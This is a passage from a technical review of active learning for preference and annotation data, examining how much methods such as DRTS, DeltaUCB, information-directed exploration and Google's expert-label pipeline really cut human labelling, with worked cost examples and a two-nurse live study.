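Melikidze and colleagues built ActiveUltraFeedback to make that prediction. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families write a response. The models range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the responses vary widely in quality. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicts each response's reward, and the average prediction plus or minus a multiple of the spread gives upper and lower bounds on that reward. A selection rule picks two responses, and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, as the judge, scores both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with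 the higher average score is labeled as preferred. After every 64 prompts, the ensemble trains on the new labels.

Melikidze and colleagues introduced two selection rules. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) works like this:

1. Draw a random score for each response from between its two bounds, and take the response with the highest score.
2. Draw new scores and take the response with the lowest.
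3. If both steps give the same response, repeat the second. After a set number of failures, take any other response at random.

DeltaUCB has no random draws. It takes the pair with the largest value of

σ(upper bound of one response − lower bound of the other)

This is the pair with the largest gap that the ensemble considers possible. An invented example with four responses shows how these rules differ from older ones:

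| Response | Predicted reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

Uncertainty sampling picks A and B, whose predicted rewards are closest. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) also picks A and B, since only they could be the best. InfoMax picks C and D, the pair with the widest uncertainty about which would win. DeltaUCB picks A and C, because C might be very bad. DRTS picks A and D about three times in four.

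### Results for language models and reward models

Melikidze and colleagues applied each rule to about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They used the pairs to train Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter starting model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The gains below are on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and RewardBench 2 tests how well a reward model ranks responses. MaxMinLCB is another bandit rule, which pairs the safest candidate for best response with its closest rival.

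| Rule | Judge's score, winner | Judge's score, loser | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

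DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good, and models trained on these pairs improved less than models trained on random pairs. DRTS found similarly good responses but paired them with bad ones, and its DPO gain was almost three times that of random selection.

The average gap of 0.96 in random pairs isn't comparable to the 0.55 at which Geng and colleagues saw gains level off. They measured the difference between two models' average scores, while the 0.96 is the average gap between the winner and loser of each pair, which is positive even if the models are equally good on average.

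With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random pairs. If random selection needed all 60,000 pairs to reach its final score, the label ratio at that score would be 0.08 to 0.17. If its score had stopped improving by 20,000 pairs, the ratio would be 0.25 to 0.5. We can't calculate a ratio at DRTS's final score because random selection never reached it.

For reward models, about 40,000 pairs matched training on the full dataset without active selection, a ratio of roughly 0.67. This saving is doubtful. Melikidze and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one that scored best on the benchmarks they report, while random selection had no settings to tune. When they ran DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average DPO gains fell slightly, to 0.114 and 0.101, still far above random selection. But the gains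 on RewardBench 2 fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection's single run. DeltaUCB beat random selection on RewardBench 2 by 0.02 to 0.06 with all four collections of prompts they tried, so it may have a small advantage.

The label count also excludes the preference data, collected by others, that was used to train the Skywork reward model on which the ensemble is built. Starting from this finished model probably lets the method avoid most of a cold start. A team working in a specialist field, where labels cost most, may have no such model.

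With DPO, 57% of DRTS's lead over random selection comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses. DRTS gained 0.259 on this benchmark and random selection gained 0.077. Without AlpacaEval 2, DRTS is still clearly ahead, with an average gain of 0.071 over five seeds compared with 0.036 for random selection. Nearly all of the remaining lead comes from TruthfulQA and the mathematics test GSM8K, and none comes from the instruction-following test IFEval.

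### Doing without labels

DeltaQwen, the last row of the table, follows Geng and colleagues' recipe. It always pairs responses from the Qwen 3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and marks the larger model's response as better. It needs no annotation, yet it had the highest average DPO gain on UltraFeedback's prompts and beat both DRTS and DeltaUCB on the other three collections. Its lead comes mostly from AlpacaEval 2, and without that benchmark DRTS did slightly better on UltraFeedback. Still, random labelling may be the wrong baseline, and a team that plans to use DPO on ordinary requests should first check whether paid labels beat free ones like DeltaQwen's.

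Rules that select pairs with large quality gaps make this problem likely, since a person's label adds little when one response scores 4.75 and the other 1.97. The trained model may benefit mainly from how the responses are paired and hardly at all from the label. A useful further baseline would have the ensemble label the pairs that DRTS picks. If those labels worked as well as the judge model's, the number of labels needed would be much smaller still.

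However, the reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs gained only 0.100, far less than one trained on random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the responses. If all the responses come from two models, a reward model can score well in training by learning to tell which one wrote each response, but that won't help it judge responses from other models.

The choice of training algorithm changes the comparison as well. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that use the same preference pairs with different loss functions:

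| Algorithm | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB | DeltaQwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.046 | 0.127 | 0.120 | 0.137 |
| IPO | 0.123 | 0.158 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| SimPO | 0.166 | 0.181 | 0.175 | 0.145 |

Switching from DPO to SimPO raised the random baseline by 0.120, more than DRTS added under DPO. With SimPO, DRTS beat random selection by only 0.015, about the standard deviation between training runs. As with image classifiers, a better training method removed most of the advantage in final performance. DRTS may still save labels, because random selection needed a large dataset to score this well, while DRTS reached its best results with far fewer pairs.

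DRTS also needs bad responses to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues changed the pool of models and measured the DPO gain again:

| Models writing responses | DPO gain with DRTS |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

When the pool was limited to the largest models, DRTS gained less than random selection did with the full pool. In on-policy training, one model writes every response, and the quality of its answers may vary much less. We therefore can't tell from the result with 30 very unequal models how much DRTS would save there.

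### Prompts with varied answers

Some prompts produce larger gaps than others. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose prompts by how much a model's responses to them differ. They define preference variance as

PVar(x) = variance of p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x)

over pairs of responses sampled from the model. The average probability is 0.5, since either response could come first. If every pair is a toss-up, the variance is 0. If every pair has a 90% favourite, it is 0.16, and the maximum is 0.25.

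Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times PVar^(1/3), so prompts with near-zero variance can't change the model much. The limit is loose, because cutting the variance to an eighth only halves it. A high variance also doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

In practice, they generated five responses per prompt and used a separate reward model to estimate the probabilities. They trained two models on two datasets, using the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The high-variance half beat the random half by an average of 1.9 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 and 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, and it led or tied in every comparison. In all three groups, the training pair was the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the prompt, so this gain is in addition to any from choosing a wide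 gap.

Picking prompts with high variance also worked better than picking those with the largest gap between any two responses, by 1 to 2 points in win rate across two datasets and three reward models. A probable reason is that one terrible response can create a large gap, while the variance is high only if many pairs have a clear favourite.

Guo and colleagues' most striking result came from training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback's prompts, which gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for the whole dataset. They call the labels human, although UltraFeedback's makers got them from an AI judge. They also didn't test a random 10% for comparison. The model trained on the whole dataset performed best about 64% of the way through training, so extra data had stopped helping, and a small random sample might have done nearly as well.

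Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, leave the same question open for mathematical reasoning because they don't report a comparison with an equal number of random pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality. Its accuracy on hard problems was within 0.65 points of that of a model trained on all 16,500 pairs.

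Another of their experiments fits poorly with the delta learning hypothesis. Training the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones still improved its mathematics, and the best and worst of the four combinations of right and wrong answers differed by only 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. But some of the gain might come from preference training in general, whichever response is preferred. Geng and colleagues had ruled that out in their own experiments, where reversing the pairs removed the gain.

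### Harm from difficult examples

If clear contrasts help, difficult pairs may do harm as well as waste labels. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of a dataset and measured the difficulty of each pair in the other half by the models' loss in predicting its label. They repeated this three times with different splits. The loss is 0.69 when a model gives each response a 50% chance of being the labelled winner and 2.3 when it gives the actual winner only a 10% chance, so the hardest pairs are the ones that the model gets confidently wrong.

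Gao and colleagues found that four models did better when trained on only the easiest half of the pairs in UltraFeedback. Their full method, which also presents the pairs in order of difficulty, raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. The unadjusted win rates rose more, partly because the method favours longer responses.

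Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs are beyond the model's ability and not simply mislabelled, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help. This is good evidence against consistently wrong labels, but weaker evidence against near-ties with arbitrary labels, since those labels would be just as arbitrary after being reversed.

Their method can't reduce annotation because it needs every label to identify the hard pairs. Their finding is still a warning for active learning, since a rule that selects a model's confident mistakes would collect many of these pairs. Muldrew and colleagues' rule does that and beat random selection in their own tests, so such pairs can't always be harmful. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) even recommends training on difficult pairs, defined as those with small gaps in implicit reward.

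The trained model's size may explain part of the disagreement. On a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, Gao and colleagues estimated that a 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest 81%. These percentages are approximate because they come from curves fitted to ten runs per model, but they suggest that a pair too hard for a small model may be useful to a larger one.

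## How much of the ten-fold and larger savings comes from choosing examples?

Two teams at Google have reported the largest savings in this field. A team at Google DeepMind matched a standard training method with less than a tenth of its labels, and projected a thousand-fold saving at a larger scale. A team at Google Ads announced a 10,000-fold reduction in training data. Both teams chose carefully which examples to label, but they also changed other parts of the pipeline, so the reported savings combine the effects of several changes.

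If the researchers also run the new pipeline with random selection, the overall label ratio splits into two factors:

new / old = (new / new with random selection) × (new with random selection / old)

Each term is the number of labels a pipeline needs to reach the same performance. The first factor on the right is the label ratio due to choosing examples, and the second is the ratio due to everything else that changed. A tenfold saving could come entirely from either one.

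The share of the savings that comes from choosing examples can also depend on the rest of the pipeline. If a selection rule helps mainly by keeping training from collapsing, it may add nothing once another fix prevents the collapse.

### Ten times fewer labels than offline training

DeepMind's result comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They began with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and collected one comparison for each of up to 200,000 prompts. A simulator answered in place of people. It was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements. They compared four versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

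- **Offline RLHF** collects every comparison from the starting model's responses, trains a reward model on them, and then uses it to train the language model.
- **Periodic RLHF** repeats this process every 25,600 comparisons, each time collecting new responses from the improved model.
- **Online RLHF** updates both models after every 64 comparisons. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them picked at random.
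- **Information-directed exploration** works like online RLHF but chooses the two responses. Of the 120 possible pairs, it picks the one for which an ensemble's predicted choice probabilities vary most.

The ensemble consists of 100 pairs of small networks on top of one shared reward model, and adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. In each pair, one network learns from the labels and the other keeps its random starting weights, which helps the ensemble's members stay different. Gleave and Irving had suspected that their ensemble failed because its members were too alike.

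Information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline RLHF with fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000, a label ratio below 0.1. But the two methods differ in much more than how they choose examples. Offline RLHF continues to collect labels for the starting model's responses long after the language model could have written better ones. It trains the language model on random pairs of responses, while both online methods, including information-directed exploration, also train it on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of 16. Some of these are responses to extra prompts that need no labels.

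Another difference is what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. In training, each response gets a signal that raises or lowers its probability:

signal = p − ½ + ε

Here p is the reward model's probability that the response beats the one it is paired with, and ε is the nudge, a small positive number. If p is 0.8 and there is no nudge, the better response gets +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. A nudge of 0.05 (an invented value) changes these to +0.35 and −0.25. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The nudge gave better results than lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint. It may work because making a bad response less likely can move probability to even worse text, and the nudge keeps some of that probability on responses the model has written.

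### The random control inside the experiment

Online RLHF is the control for the effect of choosing examples. It has the nudge, the frequent updates and the same 16 responses per prompt, but picks two of them at random. Its reward model also has a simpler final layer, but this probably matters little, because Asghari and colleagues found that a more complex one didn't help the other methods.

They plot the win rates of both methods but don't state how many labels online RLHF needed to match information-directed exploration. They say only that all three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF and that information-directed exploration did particularly well. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, similarly describes online and periodic RLHF as helping without closing the gap. That leaves a wide range of possibilities. If the overall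 saving is exactly tenfold, from 200,000 labels to 20,000, it could divide up like this:

| Labels that online RLHF needs | Saving from the other changes | Saving from selection | Label ratio for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2-fold | 5-fold | 0.2 |
| 40,000 | 5-fold | 2-fold | 0.5 |
| 25,000 | 8-fold | 1.25-fold | 0.8 |

Periodic RLHF can't narrow the range at the headline budget of 20,000 comparisons, because it is identical to offline RLHF until it first retrains, after 25,600 comparisons.

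Separating the causes therefore takes one more number from an experiment DeepMind has already run, ideally averaged over several training runs. DeepMind could divide up the rest of the saving by adding the nudge and the highest- and lowest-scoring pairs to offline RLHF one at a time. Even without these comparisons, the result suggests that a team still collecting all its labels on the starting model's responses is wasting most of them. If the online control accounts for most of the gain, that team could avoid much of the waste without a selection rule.

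The simulator is a more serious limitation, because it both supplied the labels and scored the trained models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used the same arrangement, and win rates there could rise while a model's responses shrank to nothing. The simulator does pick each winner at random according to its predicted probability, so perfectly consistent labels don't explain the saving.

### The thousand-fold projection

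Asghari and colleagues didn't measure a thousand-fold saving. They fitted a curve to the win rates of offline RLHF and another to those of information-directed exploration, then extended both:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how quickly it approaches 100%. Each method gets its own a and b. Setting the two win rates equal shows how many offline labels match a given number of actively chosen ones:

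n_offline = a_offline × (n_active / a_active)^(b_active / b_offline)

If b_active is larger than b_offline, the saving grows without limit as labels accumulate. Asghari and colleagues report that 20,000 active labels match about 200,000 offline labels, and project that a million active labels would match a billion offline ones. Both can be true only if b_active is about 2.2 times b_offline.

The projection is very sensitive to that ratio. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 labels, the saving at a million labels is about 230-fold with a ratio of 1.8 and about 70-fold with a ratio of 1.5. The projection also assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels as anyone collected.

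The formula assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, every learning curve appeared to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If information-directed exploration levels off below 100%, its saving could stop growing. If offline RLHF levels off at a lower win rate than information-directed exploration, no number of offline labels will close the gap, and the ratio becomes meaningless. In any case, the thousand-fold figure is a comparison with offline RLHF, so it doesn't measure how much choosing examples saves.

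### An earlier tenfold saving over random pairs

That earlier experiment does include a tenfold saving over random selection. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained only a reward model on top of a small version of Gemini, which they left unchanged. For each prompt, the language model generated 100 responses and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. They measured how often a simulator preferred this response to an ordinary one from the same language model, using 2,048 prompts and averaging over five runs.

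In the random control, called passive exploration, the simulator compared two ordinary responses from the language model. Double Thompson sampling used an ensemble of ten networks to choose, from 100 responses, two that could each be the best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match passive exploration's performance after 30,000.

This is much better evidence for selection than a comparison with offline training, but two details of the experiment favoured the active method. One is that the experiment used its reward model to pick the best of 100 responses. That requires telling excellent responses apart, and a random pair has only a 2% chance of including the best one, whereas double Thompson sampling uses its labels to compare the top responses. A team that uses its reward model in another way might save less.

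The other is a limit on memory. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained each reward model on only its 3,200 most recent comparisons. After 30,000 comparisons, passive exploration was training on about a tenth of its labels, although the earlier ones had already shaped the network. Every method had the same limit, but it probably flattened the learning curves, which enlarges the measured saving. Without the limit, passive exploration might have needed far fewer than 30,000 comparisons.

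Noise-free labels can't explain this saving either, because the simulator's labels were noisy. It would give the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time on average, less often than Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with one another.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested DeepMind's 2026 selection rule, which they called infomax. It did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suggest that it keeps gathering information about responses already known to be poor. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, a rule also called infomax did worse than random selection when they used the labels for DPO. The rule may work better when the language model improves during training, because poor responses then become rarer among the 16 candidates. If so, part of the gain from selection in 2026 depended on the online updates, and a team couldn't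 expect that part from the rule alone.

### Changing one part at a time

Two other groups tested which parts of their own methods mattered. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Their method, SEA, picks one response by Thompson sampling, then pairs it with the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. SEA needed two to five times fewer labels than online training with random pairs. However, SEA also trains the language model on extra comparisons labelled by its own ensemble, which the random control does not use.

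Liu and colleagues added SEA's components one at a time on the 1-billion-parameter model. Active selection with only the simulator's labels beat random online training, and adding the ensemble's labels improved the results further. In another comparison, both active selection and the random control used an ensemble to pick the best of several responses at test time, so they differed only in selection. Active selection still did better. These results appear only in plots, so the two- to fivefold saving is best treated as an upper limit on what SEA's selection rule achieved by itself.

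A selection rule can also stop helping as models grow. Liu and colleagues tested Muldrew and colleagues' rule in the same online setup. The rule clearly beat random pairs on the 1-billion-parameter model but performed almost the same as random on the 6.9-billion-parameter one. This fits the results in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which tested the same rule on other models.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) includes a control that many studies lack. Its method requests a label for a prompt when an ensemble of reward models disagrees about which of 20 responses is best, and otherwise uses the ensemble's prediction. A separate reward model, rather than people, supplied the requested labels.

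Compared with ordinary online DPO, AERO seems to save almost as much as DeepMind's method does. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, AERO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 13.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with 6,800 labels, while online DPO reached 12.9% with 64,000. AlpacaEval's judge didn't supply the training labels, so this result is more convincing than a score from the judge that did. But these are single runs, and the saving was much less clear on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. There, AERO reached 10.0% with 5,700 labels, while online DPO reached 10.2% with 38,400 and then fell to 8.8% at 64,000.

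Singhal and colleagues then tested the Llama model with random choice in place of the disagreement rule. The random version got real labels for the same share of prompts and kept the same pair selection, machine labelling and training. Over three paired runs, AERO had the higher average win rate at every label budget that both versions reached. Singhal and colleagues conclude that most of the saving comes from choosing which prompts get real labels, though they show the gap only in a plot.

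Singhal and colleagues' random-routing control isolates the choice of prompts, but that choice has two effects. Random routing wastes some real labels on easy prompts, and it leaves some difficult prompts to the ensemble, which probably labels them less accurately. A team that doesn't train on machine labels would avoid the second problem, so choosing prompts might save it less than it saved Singhal and colleagues.

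### Google's 10,000-fold claim

At Google Ads, Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a way to train language models to recognise adverts that break policy, such as clickbait. It works in rounds:

1. Give a language model a description of clickbait and have it sort a large collection of adverts into clickbait and benign.
2. Group similar adverts within each category, and look for clickbait groups that overlap with benign ones.
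3. In each overlap, find the adverts that are closest together but have opposite labels, and send them to experts. If there are too many, favour pairs that cover more of the collection.
4. Use some of the expert labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it, then repeat until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another or stops improving.

The method thus selects adverts that are near the model's decision boundary and spread out along it. Krause and Chang tested it on an easier and a harder classification task, with two small Gemini models. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task.

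They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The results were:

| Agreement with experts | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
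| 3.25-billion-parameter model, chosen expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, chosen expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model did much better with the expert labels, and agreed with experts almost as well as the crowd workers did. The smaller model's results hardly changed. Krause and Chang used about 450 training examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, which is 222 and 400 times fewer than 100,000. If the expert labels used for testing are also counted, the reductions are roughly 150-fold and 250-fold. The 10,000-fold figure refers to larger systems that Google uses in production, and Krause and Chang give no results for those systems.

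### Several changes at once

These reductions don't measure what selection saved, because the two training sets differed in other important ways. Experts labelled one and crowd workers the other. About 40% of the adverts in the expert set were violations, compared with about 5% in the crowd set. Krause and Chang did not train a version on randomly chosen adverts with expert labels.

They also didn't test smaller numbers of crowd labels, so it isn't clear that the models needed 100,000. If the models trained on crowd labels stopped improving after 5,000, the reduction would be 11- to 20-fold. Such an early plateau is particularly likely for the 1.8-billion-parameter model, which agreed poorly with the experts after either kind of training. Without a score from before fine-tuning, its equal results could mean that it learned as much from 250 labels as from 100,000, or that it learned little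 from either set.

The test examples came from the same selection process as the expert training set. They were borderline cases and included a far higher share of violations than ordinary traffic, in which fewer than 1% of adverts are clickbait. A model trained mostly on benign adverts may have learned to flag very few, which would greatly lower its score on such a test.

An invented example shows how much the threshold for flagging an advert could matter. Suppose the test has 40 violations and 60 benign adverts, and a model flags 15 of the violations and 3 of the benign ones. It agrees with the experts on 72% of the adverts, chance agreement is 56.4%, and kappa is 0.36. If the team lowers the threshold, the model might catch 27 violations and wrongly flag 12 benign adverts. Kappa would rise to 0.48 with no new labels or training. That gain is more than half of the larger model's improvement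 on the easier task, from 0.36 to 0.56.

Class balance is unlikely to explain everything, though, since the smaller model had the same change in balance and barely improved. Label quality matters too. Krause and Chang say that the chosen examples reliably beat crowd labels only when agreement among the experts is above about 0.8, so choosing good examples wasn't enough by itself.

A few more training runs could separate these causes:

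| Training set | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| 450 random crowd-labelled adverts | All 100,000 crowd-labelled adverts | Value of the extra crowd labels |
| Chosen adverts with crowd labels | The same adverts with expert labels | Label quality |
| 450 random adverts with expert labels | 450 expert-labelled adverts, 40% of them violations but otherwise random | Class balance |
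| 450 expert-labelled adverts, 40% of them violations but otherwise random | 450 chosen adverts with expert labels | Choosing adverts near the boundary |

Comparing label quality might need no new annotation, because Krause and Chang already used crowd labels for the chosen adverts to measure agreement with experts. Every model should also be tested on ordinary traffic, with enough violations to measure how many the model catches.

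The random expert-labelled set would probably do badly, because 450 adverts from ordinary traffic would include at most four or five violations. Selection helps by finding more violations, as it did for OpenAI's classifier for harmful text. But a team might get most of that benefit more simply, by having the first language model sort the adverts and then labelling random examples from each category until it has enough violations. The clustering and the search for neighbouring pairs would be justified only if they improved on that baseline.

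Even without these comparisons, the experiment shows that a few hundred well-chosen expert labels can be more useful than 100,000 crowd labels for a task like this one. This helps a team decide whether to hire a few experts or a large crowd. A team that already has expert labels and a balanced dataset would benefit only from choosing adverts near the boundary, and Krause and Chang didn't measure that benefit.

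## Do fewer labels mean less human work?

Fewer labels don't necessarily mean less human work. Selection rules often pick examples that take people longer to judge, and a team may need extra labels to get the rule working. When two nurses tested an active method against random sampling for two hours each, the method used about a third as many sentences, but the resulting model was slightly better for one nurse and slightly worse for the other.

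### A cost account

The full cost of a set of human judgements is

cost = wage × (training labels × minutes per label + minutes on tuning labels + minutes on test labels + paid waiting time) + computation

Most studies count only the training labels. An invented example shows how much the other terms can matter:

| | Random sampling | Active method |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 10,000 at 2 minutes | 5,000 at 3 minutes |
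| Extra labels to tune the selection rule | None | 1,000 at 2 minutes |
| Total time | 20,000 minutes | 17,000 minutes |

The active method halves the training labels but saves only 15% of the time. If both teams also need 2,000 test labels at 2 minutes each, the totals rise to 24,000 and 21,000 minutes, and the saving falls to 12.5%.

The same account gives a break-even label ratio, above which the active method costs more than random sampling. Let N be the number of labels random sampling needs, t_r and t_a the minutes per label for random and actively chosen examples, and F the active method's extra costs in minutes. (F includes tuning and waiting, plus the computing bill divided by the wage per minute.) If ρ is the label ratio, the two methods cost the same when

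ρ N t_a + F = N t_r

so the break-even ratio is

ρ* = (t_r / t_a) × (1 − F / (N t_r))

In the example, this is (2/3) × (1 − 2,000/20,000) = 0.6. The lowest ratio Kath and colleagues measured for any method was 0.63, which would therefore mean a small loss under these assumptions.

F is largely fixed, so the break-even ratio depends on the size of the project. With 100,000 random labels instead of 10,000, the ratio rises to 0.66. With 1,000, it is zero, because tuning alone takes as long as random labelling would.

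The wage cancels out only if the same people can label both sets. If the harder examples need specialists who earn three times as much, the break-even ratio in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

Some rules could make labelling faster by choosing pairs with one good answer and one terrible one, which a person can probably judge more quickly than a random pair. If such pairs took 1.5 minutes, the break-even ratio would be 1.2, and a method could save time even if it used more labels than random sampling. However, a person's label seems to add least on these pairs.

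The time needed per comparison is poorly known. Gleave and Irving assumed five minutes, at which rate 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work. At two minutes each, they would take about 1.6 years. A limited search found no current published price for expert comparisons of language-model responses, so the wages used here are invented.

### A live test with two nurses

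The most detailed live evidence comes from a task in which people mark the medical problems, treatments and tests mentioned in clinical notes. In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017) built a system that chose which sentences a nurse would label next and retrained its model as the nurse worked. Their selection rule, CAUSE, groups similar sentences, ranks the groups by the model's average uncertainty and takes the most uncertain sentence from each of the top groups.

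They first simulated the task with existing labels, measuring cost by the number of words. After about 7,200 words, CAUSE's model scored 0.713 and random sampling's scored 0.696, on a measure that combines the share of terms a model finds with the share of its marks that are correct. Two nurses then spent 120 minutes labelling with each method:

| | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, CAUSE | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, CAUSE |
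|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
| Words per sentence | 12.2 | 27.0 | 11.3 | 27.0 |
| Words per minute | 67.7 | 53.3 | 62.4 | 54.3 |
| Terms marked | 945 | 926 | 882 | 948 |
| Quality of the nurse's labels | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Final model's score | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

A sentence chosen by CAUSE took about 2.8 times as long to label as a random one, mostly because it was longer. The nurses also labeled 13 to 21% fewer words per minute on the chosen sentences. The simulation measured work by counting words, so it accounted for the extra length but not the slower pace. The nurses were no less accurate on the chosen sentences.

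Each nurse marked roughly 900 terms in two hours with either method, so CAUSE mainly fit the same amount of work into fewer sentences. This looked like a saving of almost two-thirds when the work was measured in sentences.

The gaps of about a point in the final scores could be due to chance, since there were only two nurses and one run per method. Both nurses also used random sampling in the first week and CAUSE in the second, so any benefit from practice would have favoured CAUSE.

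Other live studies of the same kind of task have had mixed results. *Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text*, from Vanderbilt University, reports that a new selection method saved about 33% of estimated annotation time in simulation and up to about 26.5% of real time for one user. In *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, Clancy, Bayer and Kozeriok found that methods widely believed to cut costs by using fewer examples looked less dependable once they accounted for the true cost of annotation. Settles, Craven and Friedland had already concluded in 2008 that needing fewer sentences doesn't guarantee a lower cost.

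Chen and colleagues propose predicting how long each example will take to label and including that time in the selection rule. Suppose one example should improve the model by 3 units and take four minutes, while another should improve it by 2 units and take two minutes. A rule that counts only labels would select the first, even though the second should give more improvement per minute of work.

### Are uncertain comparisons slower to judge?

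Each comparison needs only one label, so a selection rule can't fit several labels into one comparison the way CAUSE did with sentences. But people still have to read both responses. Muldrew and colleagues' prompt-entropy score tends to be higher when answers are long, so choosing prompts by that score may increase reading time.

Near-ties could instead be slow to label because they are hard to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset labelled by people and AI models together, reports that annotators repeatedly came across pairs that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context. Even trained annotators struggled to decide confidently which response was better. The paper doesn't report how long these pairs took to label, but an uncertainty rule would probably give annotators more of them.

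Such pairs can also require more than one annotator. If a team asks three people to judge each near-tie and takes the majority view, the 5,000 chosen comparisons in the example take 45,000 minutes, more than twice as long as labelling 10,000 random ones once. If the team has no way to handle disagreement, the labels may harm the reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant patterns, such as text formatting.

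Expertise is another constraint. According to the same project, its annotators may not have been experts in every kind of mathematics and coding problem, and its researchers helped with the later stages of annotation. If a rule selects mostly technical questions where the model is unsure, the people qualified to answer them may be few and expensive.

### Waiting and computation

People may have to wait while the model retrains between batches. Suppose ten annotators label the 5,000 chosen comparisons in batches of 64, which makes 79 batches with 78 gaps between them. Oh and colleagues measured about three minutes for a round of active selection and training, 20 times as long as with random sampling. If the team pays all ten people to wait, the gaps add about 2,350 minutes of paid time, and the active method's advantage shrinks from 3,000 minutes to 650. Annotators also have to wait for the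 slowest person to finish each batch before anyone can start the next. The extra computing would cost about $15 at $4 an hour.

Batches of 500 would reduce the waiting to about 270 minutes if each round still took three minutes, but the model would choose more comparisons without having learned from the most recent labels. Chen and colleagues avoided the wait by training in the background while the nurses continued with sentences that an earlier version of the model had ranked. They acknowledge that this may have weakened CAUSE when training was slow.

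Scoring candidates usually costs little compared with having people label them. Diddee and Ippolito's prices work out to about 0.07 cents per instruction example scored with DEITA and 0.2 cents with Cherry. A two-minute human comparison costs $1 at $30 an hour, so even scoring 100 candidates for every label would add only 7 to 21 cents.

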